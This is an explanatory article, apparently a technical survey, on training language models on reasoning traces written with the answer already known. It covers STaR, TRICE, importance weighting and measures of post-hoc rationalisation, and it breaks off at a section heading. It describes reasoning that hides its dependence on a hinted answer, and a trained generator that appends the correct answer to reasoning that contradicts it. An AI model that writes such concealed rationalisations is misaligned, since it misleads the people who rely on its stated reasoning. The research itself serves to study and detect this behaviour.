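# Training on reasoning written from a known answer: rationalised traces and thought bootstrapping

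## Why training pipelines show a model the answer and ask for the reasoning

Much of the data that developers use to train AI models contains correct answers without the reasoning behind them. For example, *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recorded people carrying out about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop programs. One task was to draw a circle in the painting program Krita, fill it with green and give it an inner shadow. The person first clicked at the far left edge of the screen, about a fifth of the way down (x = 0.0208, y = 0.2178, as fractions of the screen's width and height). The recording includes the screen, the click and its timing, but not why the person clicked there.

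The reason for the click matters when training a model on the recording, because the model will later see screens where the right button is somewhere else. So Nayak and colleagues gave each step, including the click, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It wrote a description of the screen, a chain of thought leading to the click, a plain-language version of the action and a reflection on the result, averaging 497 words per step. The text is a guess, although it reads like the thinking of a person at work. For this click, it places Krita's shape tools in the "lower-middle section" of the toolbar, which doesn't fit well with a click a fifth of the way down the screen.

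A reasoning trace, also called a rationale, a thought or a chain of thought, is the series of written steps that come before an answer or an action. Developers mostly use traces for supervised fine-tuning. They give an existing model a question followed by a trace and an answer, and adjust its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to each next word of the trace. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) writes such data as triples (x, y, r), where x is a question, y is its answer, and r is a trace from a large reasoning model. The model that writes the traces is the generator, and the model that trains on them is the student. They may be the same model. After training, the student gets only x and has to produce both r and y.

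People can't read hundreds of thousands of traces, so pipelines rely on automatic checks. The most common is the final-answer filter, which keeps a trace only if its final answer is correct. *OCC-RAG* (2026), a project on question answering, compares each trace's answer with the reference answer by exact match and has a small model re-check the failures. This kind of filter doesn't check the steps before the answer, so it can keep traces with faulty reasoning.

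A trace is answer-blind if the generator is given only the question, and answer-conditioned if it is also given the correct answer or the recorded action, as Claude was with the Krita click. The final-answer filter rejects far fewer answer-conditioned traces, because a capable model that is given the answer rarely ends on a different one.

### The Self-Taught Reasoner

The practice goes back to Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner). They had thousands of questions with answers, but about ten worked examples with reasoning. They wanted GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, to write its own training data.

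1. Put the worked examples in front of each question and let the model write a trace and an answer.
2. If the answer is right, keep the trace.
3. If it is wrong, ask again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and keep the new trace if it ends on that answer.
4. Store the hinted trace beside the original question, without the hint, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".
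5. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept.
6. Use the tuned model as the next generator and start over, until accuracy stops rising.

The hint can be a single word. Zelikman and colleagues give an example from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options are a mouth, a grocery cart, a super market, a fruit basket and a fruit market. The hinted prompt has the word "CORRECT" next to "grocery cart". The model then writes that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout, and that a cart makes the most sense for holding them, so the answer is the grocery cart. Once the hint is removed, a reader cannot tell from the trace that the model was given the answer.

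Step 3 is there because the loop runs dry without it. A question that the model gets wrong leaves no trace to train on, so the model goes on practising what it can already do. Zelikman and colleagues put this in the terms of reinforcement learning, where the update to the model sums, over sampled traces, the quantity

1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r̂ | x).

Here r̂ and ŷ are the sampled trace and answer, and the first factor is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, the question therefore contributes zero, however often it is repeated.

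They also tried the obvious alternative, which is to sample more traces at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. The resulting models were consistently worse than models from the plain loop without hints. More of the traces reached a right answer through wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working decayed into nonsense. Ten samples also take about ten times as long as one. (UI-TARS, a later computer-use agent from ByteDance, nevertheless went back to repeated sampling without the answer.)

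How much hints improved accuracy depended heavily on the task. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 68.8% without hints to 72.5% with them. GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning to give answers directly. The final model's data included hinted traces for only 8.5% of the training questions, and GPT-J missed the answer to another 13% even with the hint.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7% with hints, or about eight more questions out of 1,319. Hints supplied traces for just 0.5% of the training questions, and the hinted version also had ten more rounds of the loop, so it is hard to credit the difference to the hints.

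Hints had their clearest effect on multi-digit addition, where they sped up learning. With hints, a single round of fine-tuning raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%, and the model learned sums of several lengths at once. Without hints, it generally had to get good at one length before it improved on the next. Addition is also the task where the final-answer filter works best, because the trace is a column-by-column calculation and a mistake in it nearly always makes the total wrong, though Zelikman and colleagues note that this was true less often when the model had the hint. By contrast, a blind guess on a five-way multiple-choice question passes the filter one time in five.

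These results come from a 6-billion-parameter model from 2022, which solved 3.1% of GSM8K when given only a few worked examples. For comparison, *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a model not much larger, scored 95.2% on a set of competition problems before any further training. When a model that strong generates the reasoning, it leaves far fewer questions unsolved, so a hint can help with far fewer of them.

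### Where answers come without reasoning

STaR gave the model the correct answer as a hint only after the model had answered wrongly. Many current pipelines put the answer in the prompt from the first attempt, because their data already includes answers and lacks only the reasoning.

Recorded computer use is the clearest case. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 22,000 tasks from people's own computers and found that fine-tuning on screenshots and actions alone gave an agent that completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard desktop benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote the reasoning for each step, with the action's code in the prompt and a red marker where the person had clicked. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. GPT-5 wrote a short inner monologue for each known action, using the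 screens before and after it and a transcript of the surrounding speech. The method is still used for strong agents such as *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which scores 86.2 on a revised version of OSWorld. The Qwen Team and XLANG Lab had a model reconstruct the reasoning behind each human action, then dropped reasoning that did not agree with the screen or the action.

Successful runs collected from closed AI models have a similar gap. The models' makers often withhold the internal reasoning, so developers get only the commands. In *CoT-Factory*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on such runs without adding any reasoning. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 18.35% to 3.33%.

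Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect of not showing the action. They asked an open model to continue from the recorded history and kept its reasoning only when it arrived at the recorded action and passed their quality checks. It succeeded on the first try on 41% of steps. After eight tries, 26% of steps still had no usable trace, and the process had taken 1,243 GPU hours. Their best generator with the action in view left fewer than 1% of steps without a usable trace and took 623 hours. This is the same argument for showing the answer as in STaR, except that an agent usually has several sensible next moves. A generator can reason well and still count as a failure because it chose a different command from the recorded one, so some of the failures that the hint fixes were not mistakes.

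Single answers from closed models, like whole runs, come without the reasoning that a student model needs to learn from. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a generator fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations to write a derivation that ends at whatever answer it is given, so that another model's answer can be used for training with reasoning attached. Question-and-answer sets, such as those written by experts, also need reasoning added if a student is to learn reasoning from them. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) points out that developers often adapt reasoning models on data with target answers but no traces, and that the models can then stop writing out their reasoning.

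Image datasets usually come with labels, so the answers are already known. *Progressive Reasoning with Primitive Correction for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) reports giving GPT-4o each image with its correct label and asking for a fluent five-step reasoning trace. For questions about images, *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes using one model to write the reasoning steps from the image, the question and the correct answer, and a second to check that the steps are logical and match the image.

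Conversations are an unusual case because the "answer" is what a person said next. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) stresses that people voice only a fraction of the thinking behind a message. A transcript leaves out the rest. *Recon* (2026) gives a model a conversation and the person's real reply, and prompts it to reconstruct the thoughts in between, which must read "as if the response has not been written yet". The usual final-answer filter does not apply, since a different reply might have been just as good.

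### Thought completion in PC Agent-E

In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) used a method they call thought completion to reconstruct the reasoning behind recorded human actions. Two people spent a day doing tasks on Windows computers while a program logged their screens, clicks and keystrokes, which yielded 312 usable recordings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then went through each recording in order. At every step it received the task, the earlier actions with the thoughts it had already written for them, the current screenshot and the action the person took, and it wrote a thought that might have led to that action.

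The screenshot had red marks where the person had clicked or dragged. The prompt tells the model not to mention them because they "were not on the screen when you made the decision", and to think in real time, without hindsight. The student will not have the answer, so the reasoning must not openly rely on it. STaR deleted its hint from the stored prompt for the same reason. *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents* (2025) had GPT-4o mini explain marked positions on a screen, and early explanations often gave away the solution by referring to the mark.

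He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model, on the 312 recordings with completed thoughts. Its success rate on 141 Windows tasks rose from 14.9% to 17.2%, a gain of about three tasks. Their finished agent, PC Agent-E, reached 36.0%, which is the figure people quote. But its training data also included nine alternative actions for every recorded step, which Claude proposed, each with its own thought, without seeing what the person had done next. The 36.0% is therefore weak evidence for thought completion. The gap between the two results also doesn't show that completed thoughts are poor training material, because PC Agent-E's training set had ten times as many actions.

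### Right answers from bad reasoning

All these pipelines assume that traces which lead to correct answers are better than traces which lead to wrong ones, an assumption Zelikman and colleagues stated openly in 2022. They also published traces that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, which a filter on final answers would keep. One question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run up to its home. The model's trace goes from the fact that squirrels are not small dogs to the answer, a tree. In another question, Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The trace includes the statement that people can wait for flights at an airport, followed by "Therefore, the answer is train station".

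The train station trace came from a run in which some training examples still contained hints, and the model appeared to have learned that the hinted option is always right, so it no longer needed the reasoning. In the everyday sense, rationalisation means arguing towards an answer already fixed, without deriving it. Zelikman and colleagues used "rationalization" more loosely, for any trace written with the hint, and such a trace may well contain a sound derivation. But the filter cannot separate sound traces from unsound ones, and the student has to work without the hint in either case. This difference between how the traces were written and what the student must do is the train-inference mismatch.

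STaR's accuracy rose with hints, though unevenly. Lee and colleagues found in 2026 that training on hinted traces can lower a student's accuracy even though every trace ends with the correct answer. Both pipelines used the same filter, so it is still unclear when a trace with a correct answer is bad to learn from.

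## Deriving and rationalising as two ways of sampling a trace

In one question from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult reasoning tasks, a fruit stand sells plums, apples and loquats. The loquats are the cheapest, and the plums cost less than the apples. The task is to name the second-most expensive fruit. A model can reach the correct answer, plums, in several ways.

- A sound derivation puts the fruits in order (apples, plums, loquats) and reads off the middle one.
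- A lucky guess reasons wrongly and picks the plums anyway. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, print one from a model they had trained. It puts the apples between the plums and the loquats in price, then answers "plums".
- An answer-first justification opens with the plums as the answer and then looks for support.

All three pass the final-answer filter, so their proportions can differ greatly between a training set written with the answer known and one written without it.

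### The trace as a missing variable

Phan and colleagues treat the trace as a latent variable, which is something that helped to produce the data but that nobody recorded. Write x for the question, y for the correct answer and z for the trace (r in the previous section). The model writes z with probability p(z | x). To keep things simple, suppose its answer is whatever the trace ends on, and let c(z, y) be 1 if z ends on y and 0 if it doesn't. The model's chance of getting the question right is then

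p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · c(z, y),

where the sum runs over every trace the model might write. Phan and colleagues train the model to raise the logarithm of this quantity, averaged over the training questions.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model wrote a particular trace, given that it reached the right answer:

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) · c(z, y) / p(y | x).

The posterior over traces given the correct answer is the model's unaided distribution with the traces that end on a wrong answer removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Scaling doesn't change the odds between the remaining traces, so if the model is 200 times more likely to write a sound derivation than an answer-first justification, the same ratio holds in the posterior.

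The posterior matters for training because it turns up in the gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters to raise log p(y | x):

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ c(z, y) · ∇p(z | x) / p(y | x)

= Σ [p(z | x) · c(z, y) / p(y | x)] · ∇ log p(z | x)

= Σ p(z | x, y) · ∇ log p(z | x).

The first line is the derivative of a logarithm. The second uses the identity ∇p = p · ∇ log p, and its bracketed term is the posterior. The last factor, ∇ log p(z | x), is the gradient that supervised fine-tuning computes when it trains on the trace z. So fine-tuning on traces from the posterior follows, on average, the gradient that makes right answers more likely, while fine-tuning on traces from any other distribution generally follows a different gradient.

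The derivation only covers the training questions. A model can also raise p(y | x) on a training question by memorising a justification for the answer. But on a new question, a model that opens with its answer has to guess it.

### Filtering and prompting

Answer-blind sampling with a final-answer filter draws exactly from the posterior. The generator writes trace z with probability p(z | x), and the filter keeps it if c(z, y) = 1. Among the kept traces, z has probability p(z | x) · c(z, y) divided by the sum of this product over all traces, which is its posterior probability. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) identifies this procedure as rejection sampling, a standard statistical method for drawing from a distribution that can't be sampled directly.

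The filter yields the student's posterior only if the generator samples from its own probabilities and is the same model as the student. STaR took the most likely word at each step instead of sampling. If the generator is a different model, the filter yields that model's posterior.

Prompting a model with the answer samples traces from a distribution q(z | x, y) that need not match the posterior. For BIG-Bench Hard, Phan and colleagues put "The answer is" and the correct option before the usual "Let's think step by step". This distribution reflects what the model has learned about text that follows such prompts, and it can favour traces that the model would almost never write without being given the answer.

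Suppose that the model could write only four traces for the fruit question, with these invented probabilities:

| Trace | Unaided, p | Blind, then filtered | Prompted with the answer, q | Weight, p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 0.200 | 79.7% | 30% | 0.667 |
| Lucky guess | 0.050 | 19.9% | 10% | 0.500 |
| Answer-first justification | 0.001 | 0.4% | 60% | 0.0017 |
| Wrong answer | 0.749 | removed | 0% | none |

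The unaided model is right with probability 0.251, so the filtered column is the first column divided by 0.251. The prompted generator is always right, but 60% of its traces are justifications that the unaided model would write once in a thousand attempts.

The last column lists the importance weights, which are the standard correction for sampling from the wrong distribution. Only traces with correct answers count in training, each in proportion to p(z | x) / q(z | x, y). Out of 1,000 prompted traces, the 300 sound derivations count for 300 × 0.667 = 200, the 100 lucky guesses for 50, and the 600 justifications for 1. Dividing by the total of 251 recovers 79.7%, 19.9% and 0.4%.

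Even then, a fifth of the training signal comes from a lucky guess. The posterior includes bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and neither the filter nor the weights can remove it. As with STaR, more of it gets through when the answer is easy to guess. Phan and colleagues found right answers with wrong reasons much less often on GSM8K, where the answer is a number, than on BIG-Bench Hard, where it is usually one of a few options.

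### One notation for two distributions

Many papers write p(z | x, y) for the distribution of traces a model produces when its prompt contains both x and y. Zelikman and colleagues (2022) used this notation and suggested treating the hinted model as a proposal distribution for the unaided one. This is the idea behind importance weighting, but their algorithm trains on hinted traces without weights. Lee, Kveton and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, test a method that keeps only STaR's hinted step, and call it "prompt posterior sampling".

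The shared notation can hide what an experiment tests. Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of training set in 2026. They write answer-blind sampling as P(c | q) and answer-conditioned sampling as P(c | q, a(q)), where c is the trace, q is the question and a(q) is its answer. But they also filter the blind traces for correct answers, which is another way of conditioning on the answer. If their notation is read as probability theory, both training sets have the same distribution, yet students trained on them scored very differently.

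Treating prompted traces as posterior samples can also lead researchers to apply a theorem to a method it doesn't cover. In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) score a trace by s(z), the probability that the model gives the reference answer after reading it. Let μ be the average score of unaided traces. They prove from Bayes' rule that the average score under the posterior is μ + Var(s)/μ, which is at least μ. They then put the reference answer in a prompt, ask for a first-person monologue that reads like a real-time discovery, and treat the output as coming from the posterior, although the proof doesn't apply to text generated this way. The score would also fail to distinguish a derivation from a justification, since a model that has just read "the answer is plums" will answer "plums".

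Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness*, start from the same formula but call their prompted version an "engineering approximation" of the posterior. They warn that it may produce traces the unaided model cannot reproduce. To guard against this, they cut the final answer off each prompted trace and keep the trace only if it makes the correct answer more likely than the model's own traces do on average. This tests whether the trace leads the unaided model to the answer, but not whether that model would have written the trace, so a justification that gives the answer in its first line could still pass.

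### TRICE

Phan and colleagues wanted to sample traces from the true posterior without discarding every question the model gets wrong at first. Their method, TRICE, stores one trace for each training question and updates it as the model learns.

1. For each question, write a trace with the answer in the prompt and store it.
2. Pick a batch of questions and have the current model write a new trace for each, without the answer.
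3. If a new trace ends on the correct answer, it replaces the stored one. If not, the stored trace stays.
4. Take a gradient step on the stored traces in the batch that are correct. Skip any question that has no correct trace yet.
5. Go back to step 2 with the updated model.

The replacement rule comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that reach a target distribution through a series of small random updates. The general rule accepts a new trace z′ in place of the stored z with probability

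min{1, [p(z′, y | x) / r(z′)] / [p(z, y | x) / r(z)]},

where r is the distribution that proposes new traces. TRICE proposes from the unaided model, so r(z) = p(z | x). Most of the expression then cancels, leaving c(z′, y) / c(z, y). When the stored trace is correct, this is 1 if the new trace is correct too and 0 if it is wrong. The hinted distribution q doesn't appear anywhere, so TRICE needs no importance weights. A hinted trace is only a placeholder until the model first succeeds unaided, which takes 1/p(y | x) proposals on average, or about four for the fruit question.

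On a hard question, the hinted trace can stay in memory for a long time. In the BIG-Bench Hard runs, TRICE visited each question about 107 times on most tasks. If the model solved a question 1% of the time throughout, the hinted trace would have about a one-in-three chance of still being there at the end, in which case the model would have trained on it at every visit. For GSM8K, Phan and colleagues initially filled the memory with unaided traces instead, because starting from hinted ones led to slower learning and worse results. They suspected that including the answer in the prompt sometimes encourages untrustworthy explanations.

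A refinement also uses wrong proposals, lowering their probability more strongly as the model becomes more accurate. This reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average. On BIG-Bench Hard, it raised accuracy from 67.8% to 72.8%.

### Why STaR neglects hard questions

Phan and colleagues read STaR as a biased version of expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between filling in missing data and refitting the model to it. The bias follows from the STaR objective, which is the expected number of right answers. For one question that is p(y | x), without the logarithm, and its gradient is

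∇p(y | x) = p(y | x) · ∇ log p(y | x).

Each question's term in the gradient derived above is now multiplied by the model's chance of solving that question. A question the model solves 1% of the time gets one ninetieth the weight of one it solves 90% of the time. Hints are supposed to make up for this, but STaR leaves out any question whose hinted attempt also fails.

The same factor appears in newer methods. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives it for fine-tuning on filtered samples and for reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method of this kind, the factor is √(p/(1 − p)), where p = p(y | x). The 90% question then counts about 30 times as much as the 1% question. So filtering can sample from the exact posterior for each question and still give hard questions too little weight in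 the training set.

Phan and colleagues compared the methods on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They left its weights alone and trained only a short series of vectors placed in front of the prompt. These are the accuracies on held-out questions, in per cent:

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Four blind traces per question, keep the correct ones | 64.6 | 77.9 |
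| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| Training to answer directly, without a trace | 70.4 | 19.4 |

On both BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K, STaR scored lowest of the methods that use traces. By the end of training, it had no valid trace for about 8% of the BIG-Bench Hard training questions and 20% of the GSM8K ones, compared with just over 1% for TRICE. On GSM8K it also scored below a model tuned on human-written solutions, which reached 58.6%.

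However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hints. STaR also trained repeatedly on a fixed set of traces, and on 19 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks its model had learned to reproduce them almost word for word. TRICE also began with hinted traces on that benchmark. On GSM8K, blind sampling with a filter scored higher than TRICE, which matched it, at 77.7%, only when its initial prompt used examples from the dataset.

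### The case for showing the answer

Sampling from q is mainly useful on hard questions, where blind sampling may produce no correct traces. If the fruit question were a hundred times harder, the unaided model might write a sound derivation with probability 0.002, a lucky guess with probability 0.0005 and a justification with probability 0.00001. A thousand blind attempts would then give two or three correct traces. If the prompted generator behaves as before, a thousand of its traces would still include 300 sound derivations, and the weights would still restore the right mixture. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², those thousand weighted traces are worth about 400 direct draws from the posterior. Showing the answer is therefore a legitimate way to sample from the posterior when the traces are weighted, and on such a question it takes far fewer samples than blind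 sampling.

There is some evidence that models can use the answer in this way. Lin and colleagues took 50 hard questions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, had failed eight times each. With the answer in the prompt, the model wrote reasoning for more than half of them that GPT-5 judged coherent and free of any sign that the answer had been given. The finished trace alone doesn't show how likely the model was to write it unaided, but the result does show that eight failures don't mean the model can't solve a question. Their full method, which also penalises the gap between prompted and unaided traces, raised the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 21.5% to 40.9%, compared with about 35% for standard reinforcement learning.

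Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, applied importance weights to ordinary web text. They treat a passage as the end product of thinking that the writer left out, so the passage plays the part of the answer. Their model reads the passage X, writes four candidate thoughts Z that might lie behind it, and gives each the weight

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X).

The method samples one candidate thought with probability proportional to its weight, then trains the next version of the model on the thought and the passage together. A candidate gets a high weight if the model could plausibly have produced it before seeing the passage and if it makes the passage likely. It gets a low weight if it is easy to write only with the passage in view. As the number of candidates grows, the sampling distribution approaches the true posterior.

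The weight makes no difference when there is only one candidate to choose from, so when Ruan and colleagues compared one, two, four and eight candidates, they were also testing the weights. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose with every increase. More candidates also help in the fruit example, where a single candidate drawn from q is a justification 60% of the time. Choosing by weight among four lowers this to about 13%, nearly all of it from cases where all four candidates are justifications, and choosing among eight lowers it to about 2%. The tests used a model with 1.1 billion parameters and mostly mathematical text, so the benefit for larger models is unknown.

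The same work also shows that thoughts written with the answer in view can be useful training data without any weights, at least for a weak model learning from a stronger one. When GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, wrote the thoughts with the passage in view, the small model trained on them reached 25.4% on MATH. It scored 19.4% after training on paraphrases with reasoning worked into the text, and 5.7% after training on the same passages alone.

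Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained a separate generator to write traces with a correct answer in its prompt, sampled eight per question, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the highest-weighted traces. The student averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks. When they removed the answer from the generator's prompt, the average fell to 48.2%, below the 51.4% from training on the original dataset alone.

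### Where the weights fail

The ratio p/q for a whole trace is the product of the ratios for each token (a word or part of a word), and a modern trace can have thousands of tokens. If each token in a 2,000-token trace is 1% less likely without the answer in view, the trace's weight is 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. Such small weights would be harmless if they were all equal, but a small difference per token makes them very unequal. If each token in another trace of the same length is 1.5% less likely, the first trace gets about 25,000 times as much weight. Because the weights have such high variance, one trace in the batch supplies nearly all of the training signal, and which one it is depends largely on chance.

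Phan and colleagues tried importance weights before they settled on TRICE. Each extra token usually makes the weight smaller, so short traces tended to get larger weights, and in some runs the model and its hinted generator began to write empty traces. Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but the generator then learned to write almost exactly what the unaided model would write and append the correct answer. In one example, the reasoning about a house renovation arrives at a loss of $10,000, but the generator then gives the correct answer of 70,000. In one run, the generator differed from the unaided model by 0.61 nats (a unit of information) over all of the reasoning and by 42.5 nats over the final answer.

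Zhou and colleagues reduced the variance by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. They acknowledge that this introduces some bias, and for answer-first traces the bias could be severe. For example, a trace might open with a sentence that is 1,000 times less likely without the answer than with it, followed by about 2,000 tokens that are equally likely either way. Its true weight would be 0.001, but the geometric mean would be 0.001 to the power of 1/2,000, or about 0.997, so the trace would count almost in full.

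How the generator is trained therefore matters a lot. Zhou and colleagues noticed that it could start leaking the answer into the reasoning, so they trained it on traces written by the unaided model, giving more weight to those that led to correct answers more often. This brings q closer to the posterior before any ratio is computed. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) goes further and trains a sampler to match the posterior itself, then fine-tunes the model on the sampler's traces. Both approaches still depend on unaided successes or a well-trained sampler, which are hardest to get on the questions where hints would help most.

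Most pipelines that show the answer skip the weights and treat every trace that passes the final-answer filter equally. They often can't compute the weights, because doing so requires the probability that the generator gave to each token, which the makers of closed models often don't provide. In the fruit example, six out of ten traces in the resulting training set would be justifications. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own unweighted answer-conditioned traces, it scored 16.2 points lower on a set of competition problems than after training on its answer-blind traces.

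## How a trace's dependence on the known answer is measured

The final-answer filter can't separate rationalisations from derivations, and reading the traces closely may not either, because a rationalisation can be fluent and true in every sentence. Suppose the question is "Which planet has the shortest day?" and the trace is "Jupiter turns once in about ten hours, which is fast for such a large planet, so the answer is Jupiter." Each statement is correct, but the trace never compares Jupiter with another planet. A trace that went through all eight planets would be a sound derivation, but a generator with the answer in its prompt could write the same words as one without it.

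Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested how well a reader can tell when a model's reasoning depends on an answer suggested in its prompt. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one option, such as an expert's opinion. When a model picked the hinted option, the task was to tell whether it would have done so without the hint. They used only traces that did not mention the hint. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, read each prompt, trace and answer. It did worse than a probe (a classifier trained on the model's internal activations) applied at the end of the trace. A probe applied before the first word of the trace did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the whole text. A stronger reader might do better. Most of the hints also pointed to wrong options, whereas training pipelines show the right answer.

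Stronger models rate the same traces differently. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rated 500 traces written with the answer in view. Claude's average score for how well the reasoning stands on its own was 4.4 out of 5, and GPT-5.4's was 3.6. Claude's average for how far the answer seemed to drive the reasoning was 3.6, and GPT-5.4's was 4.5. The two models agreed on which ways of generating traces worked best, so such ratings are more useful for comparing methods than for judging a single trace.

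### The answer-first rate

Lee and colleagues used a simpler sign of rationalisation in their 2026 experiment, which is how early the answer appears. Let pos(c) be the position of the first mention of the correct answer in trace c, where 0 is the start of the reasoning and 1 is the end. The answer-first rate of a set C of traces is the share that mention the answer within the first fifth:

AFR(C) = (1/|C|) · Σ 1[pos(c) < 0.2].

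They had Qwen3-8B write one correct trace with the answer in view and one without it for each of 935 maths problems:

| | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first rate | 26.6% | 47.4% |
| Median position of first mention | 0.587 | 0.297 |
| Answer within the first 5% of the trace | 13.3% | 41.9% |
| Answer within the first 1,000 characters | 12.2% | 42.0% |
| Median length in characters | 24,700 | 18,200 |

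The choice of one fifth as the cut-off matters little. The share of answer-conditioned traces that count as answer-first is 43% with a cut-off of 10% and 50% with a cut-off of 30%. Most early mentions come right at the start. The answer-conditioned traces are shorter, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the gap also appears when the window is a fixed number of characters.

The rate works best when the answer is a short string that a program can search for. For code, where the answer is a whole program, Lee and colleagues searched the reasoning for a verbatim fragment of the reference solution. In 379 pairs of traces for basic Python problems, such a fragment appeared within the first fifth of 1.3% of the blind traces and 13.0% of the answer-conditioned ones. It appeared somewhere in 12.2% of the blind traces and 92.1% of the answer-conditioned ones. Most of the answer-conditioned traces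 therefore copied from the solution, but too late for a rule about the first fifth to catch.

### Lexical, trajectory and probabilistic anchoring

Peng and colleagues wanted measures that also work for open-ended requests, where the answer is a full reply with no single correct wording. They call a trace's dependence on the visible answer anchoring, and they measure it in the trace's words, in its token-by-token generation and in the information it carries about the answer. Their formulas use Q for the question, A for the answer and R for the trace. For example:

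- Q: "Which planet has the shortest day?"
- A: "Jupiter, whose day lasts about ten hours."
- R: "The giant planets spin fastest. Saturn takes eleven hours to turn, and Jupiter takes less."

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the trace:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) · min(tf_R(w), tf_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) · tf_A(w).

Both sums run over the content words w of the answer that are not in the question. The counts tf_R(w) and tf_A(w) are how often w occurs in the trace and in the answer, and the weight idf(w) is larger for words that are rare across the answers. In the example, "day" is excluded because it is in the question, which leaves "Jupiter", "lasts", "ten" and "hours". If "Jupiter" has weight 6 and the others have weight 2 each, the total is 12. The trace contains "Jupiter" and "hours", so its score is 8/12, or 0.67.

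Trajectory anchoring is the average amount by which seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token:

A_traj = (1/|R|) · Σ [H(p(· | Q, R before t)) − H(p(· | Q, A, R before t))].

The sum runs over the positions t in the trace, and H is entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one next token and larger when it spreads it over many. Suppose that just before "Jupiter" in the example, a model without the answer gives Jupiter a probability of 1/2 and Uranus and Neptune 1/4 each, an entropy of 1.5 bits. Given the answer, the model puts almost all its probability on "Jupiter", so the entropy is close to zero. If the answer makes no difference anywhere else, the score for this 15-word trace is 1.5/15, or 0.1 bits per word. Calculating this for every token of a long trace takes a lot of compute, so Peng and colleagues sample five positions, at 10%,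 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the trace.

Probabilistic anchoring is the share of the answer's surprisal that the trace removes. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, so an unlikely answer has a high surprisal. Let ℓ(A | C) be the average base-2 logarithm of the probability that a scoring model gives to each token of the answer after reading C. Then

A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)],

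with negative results set to 0. If the Jupiter answer costs 2 bits per token after the question alone and 1.5 bits after the question and the trace, the trace has removed 0.5 of 2 bits, so the score is 0.25. The trace makes "Jupiter" easy to predict but gives little help with the rest of the sentence.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer affects the trace, while probabilistic anchoring measures how much the trace reveals about the answer. The two measures can differ widely for the same trace.

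To get baseline values, Peng and colleagues took requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Qwen3-Max wrote the answers, then a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote the traces. For traces written from a plain prompt that included the answer, seeing the answer reduced the entropy by an average of 0.315 per token, compared with 0.023 for traces written from the question alone. The traces written with the answer reduced the answer's surprisal by 5.8%, compared with 0.26% for those written without it.

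An earlier version of the work measured how the entropy rose and fell over a trace. That measure was dropped because it never compared generation with and without the answer, and because longer traces tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between score and length. For trajectory anchoring, the correlation with length is −0.07.

### The four zones

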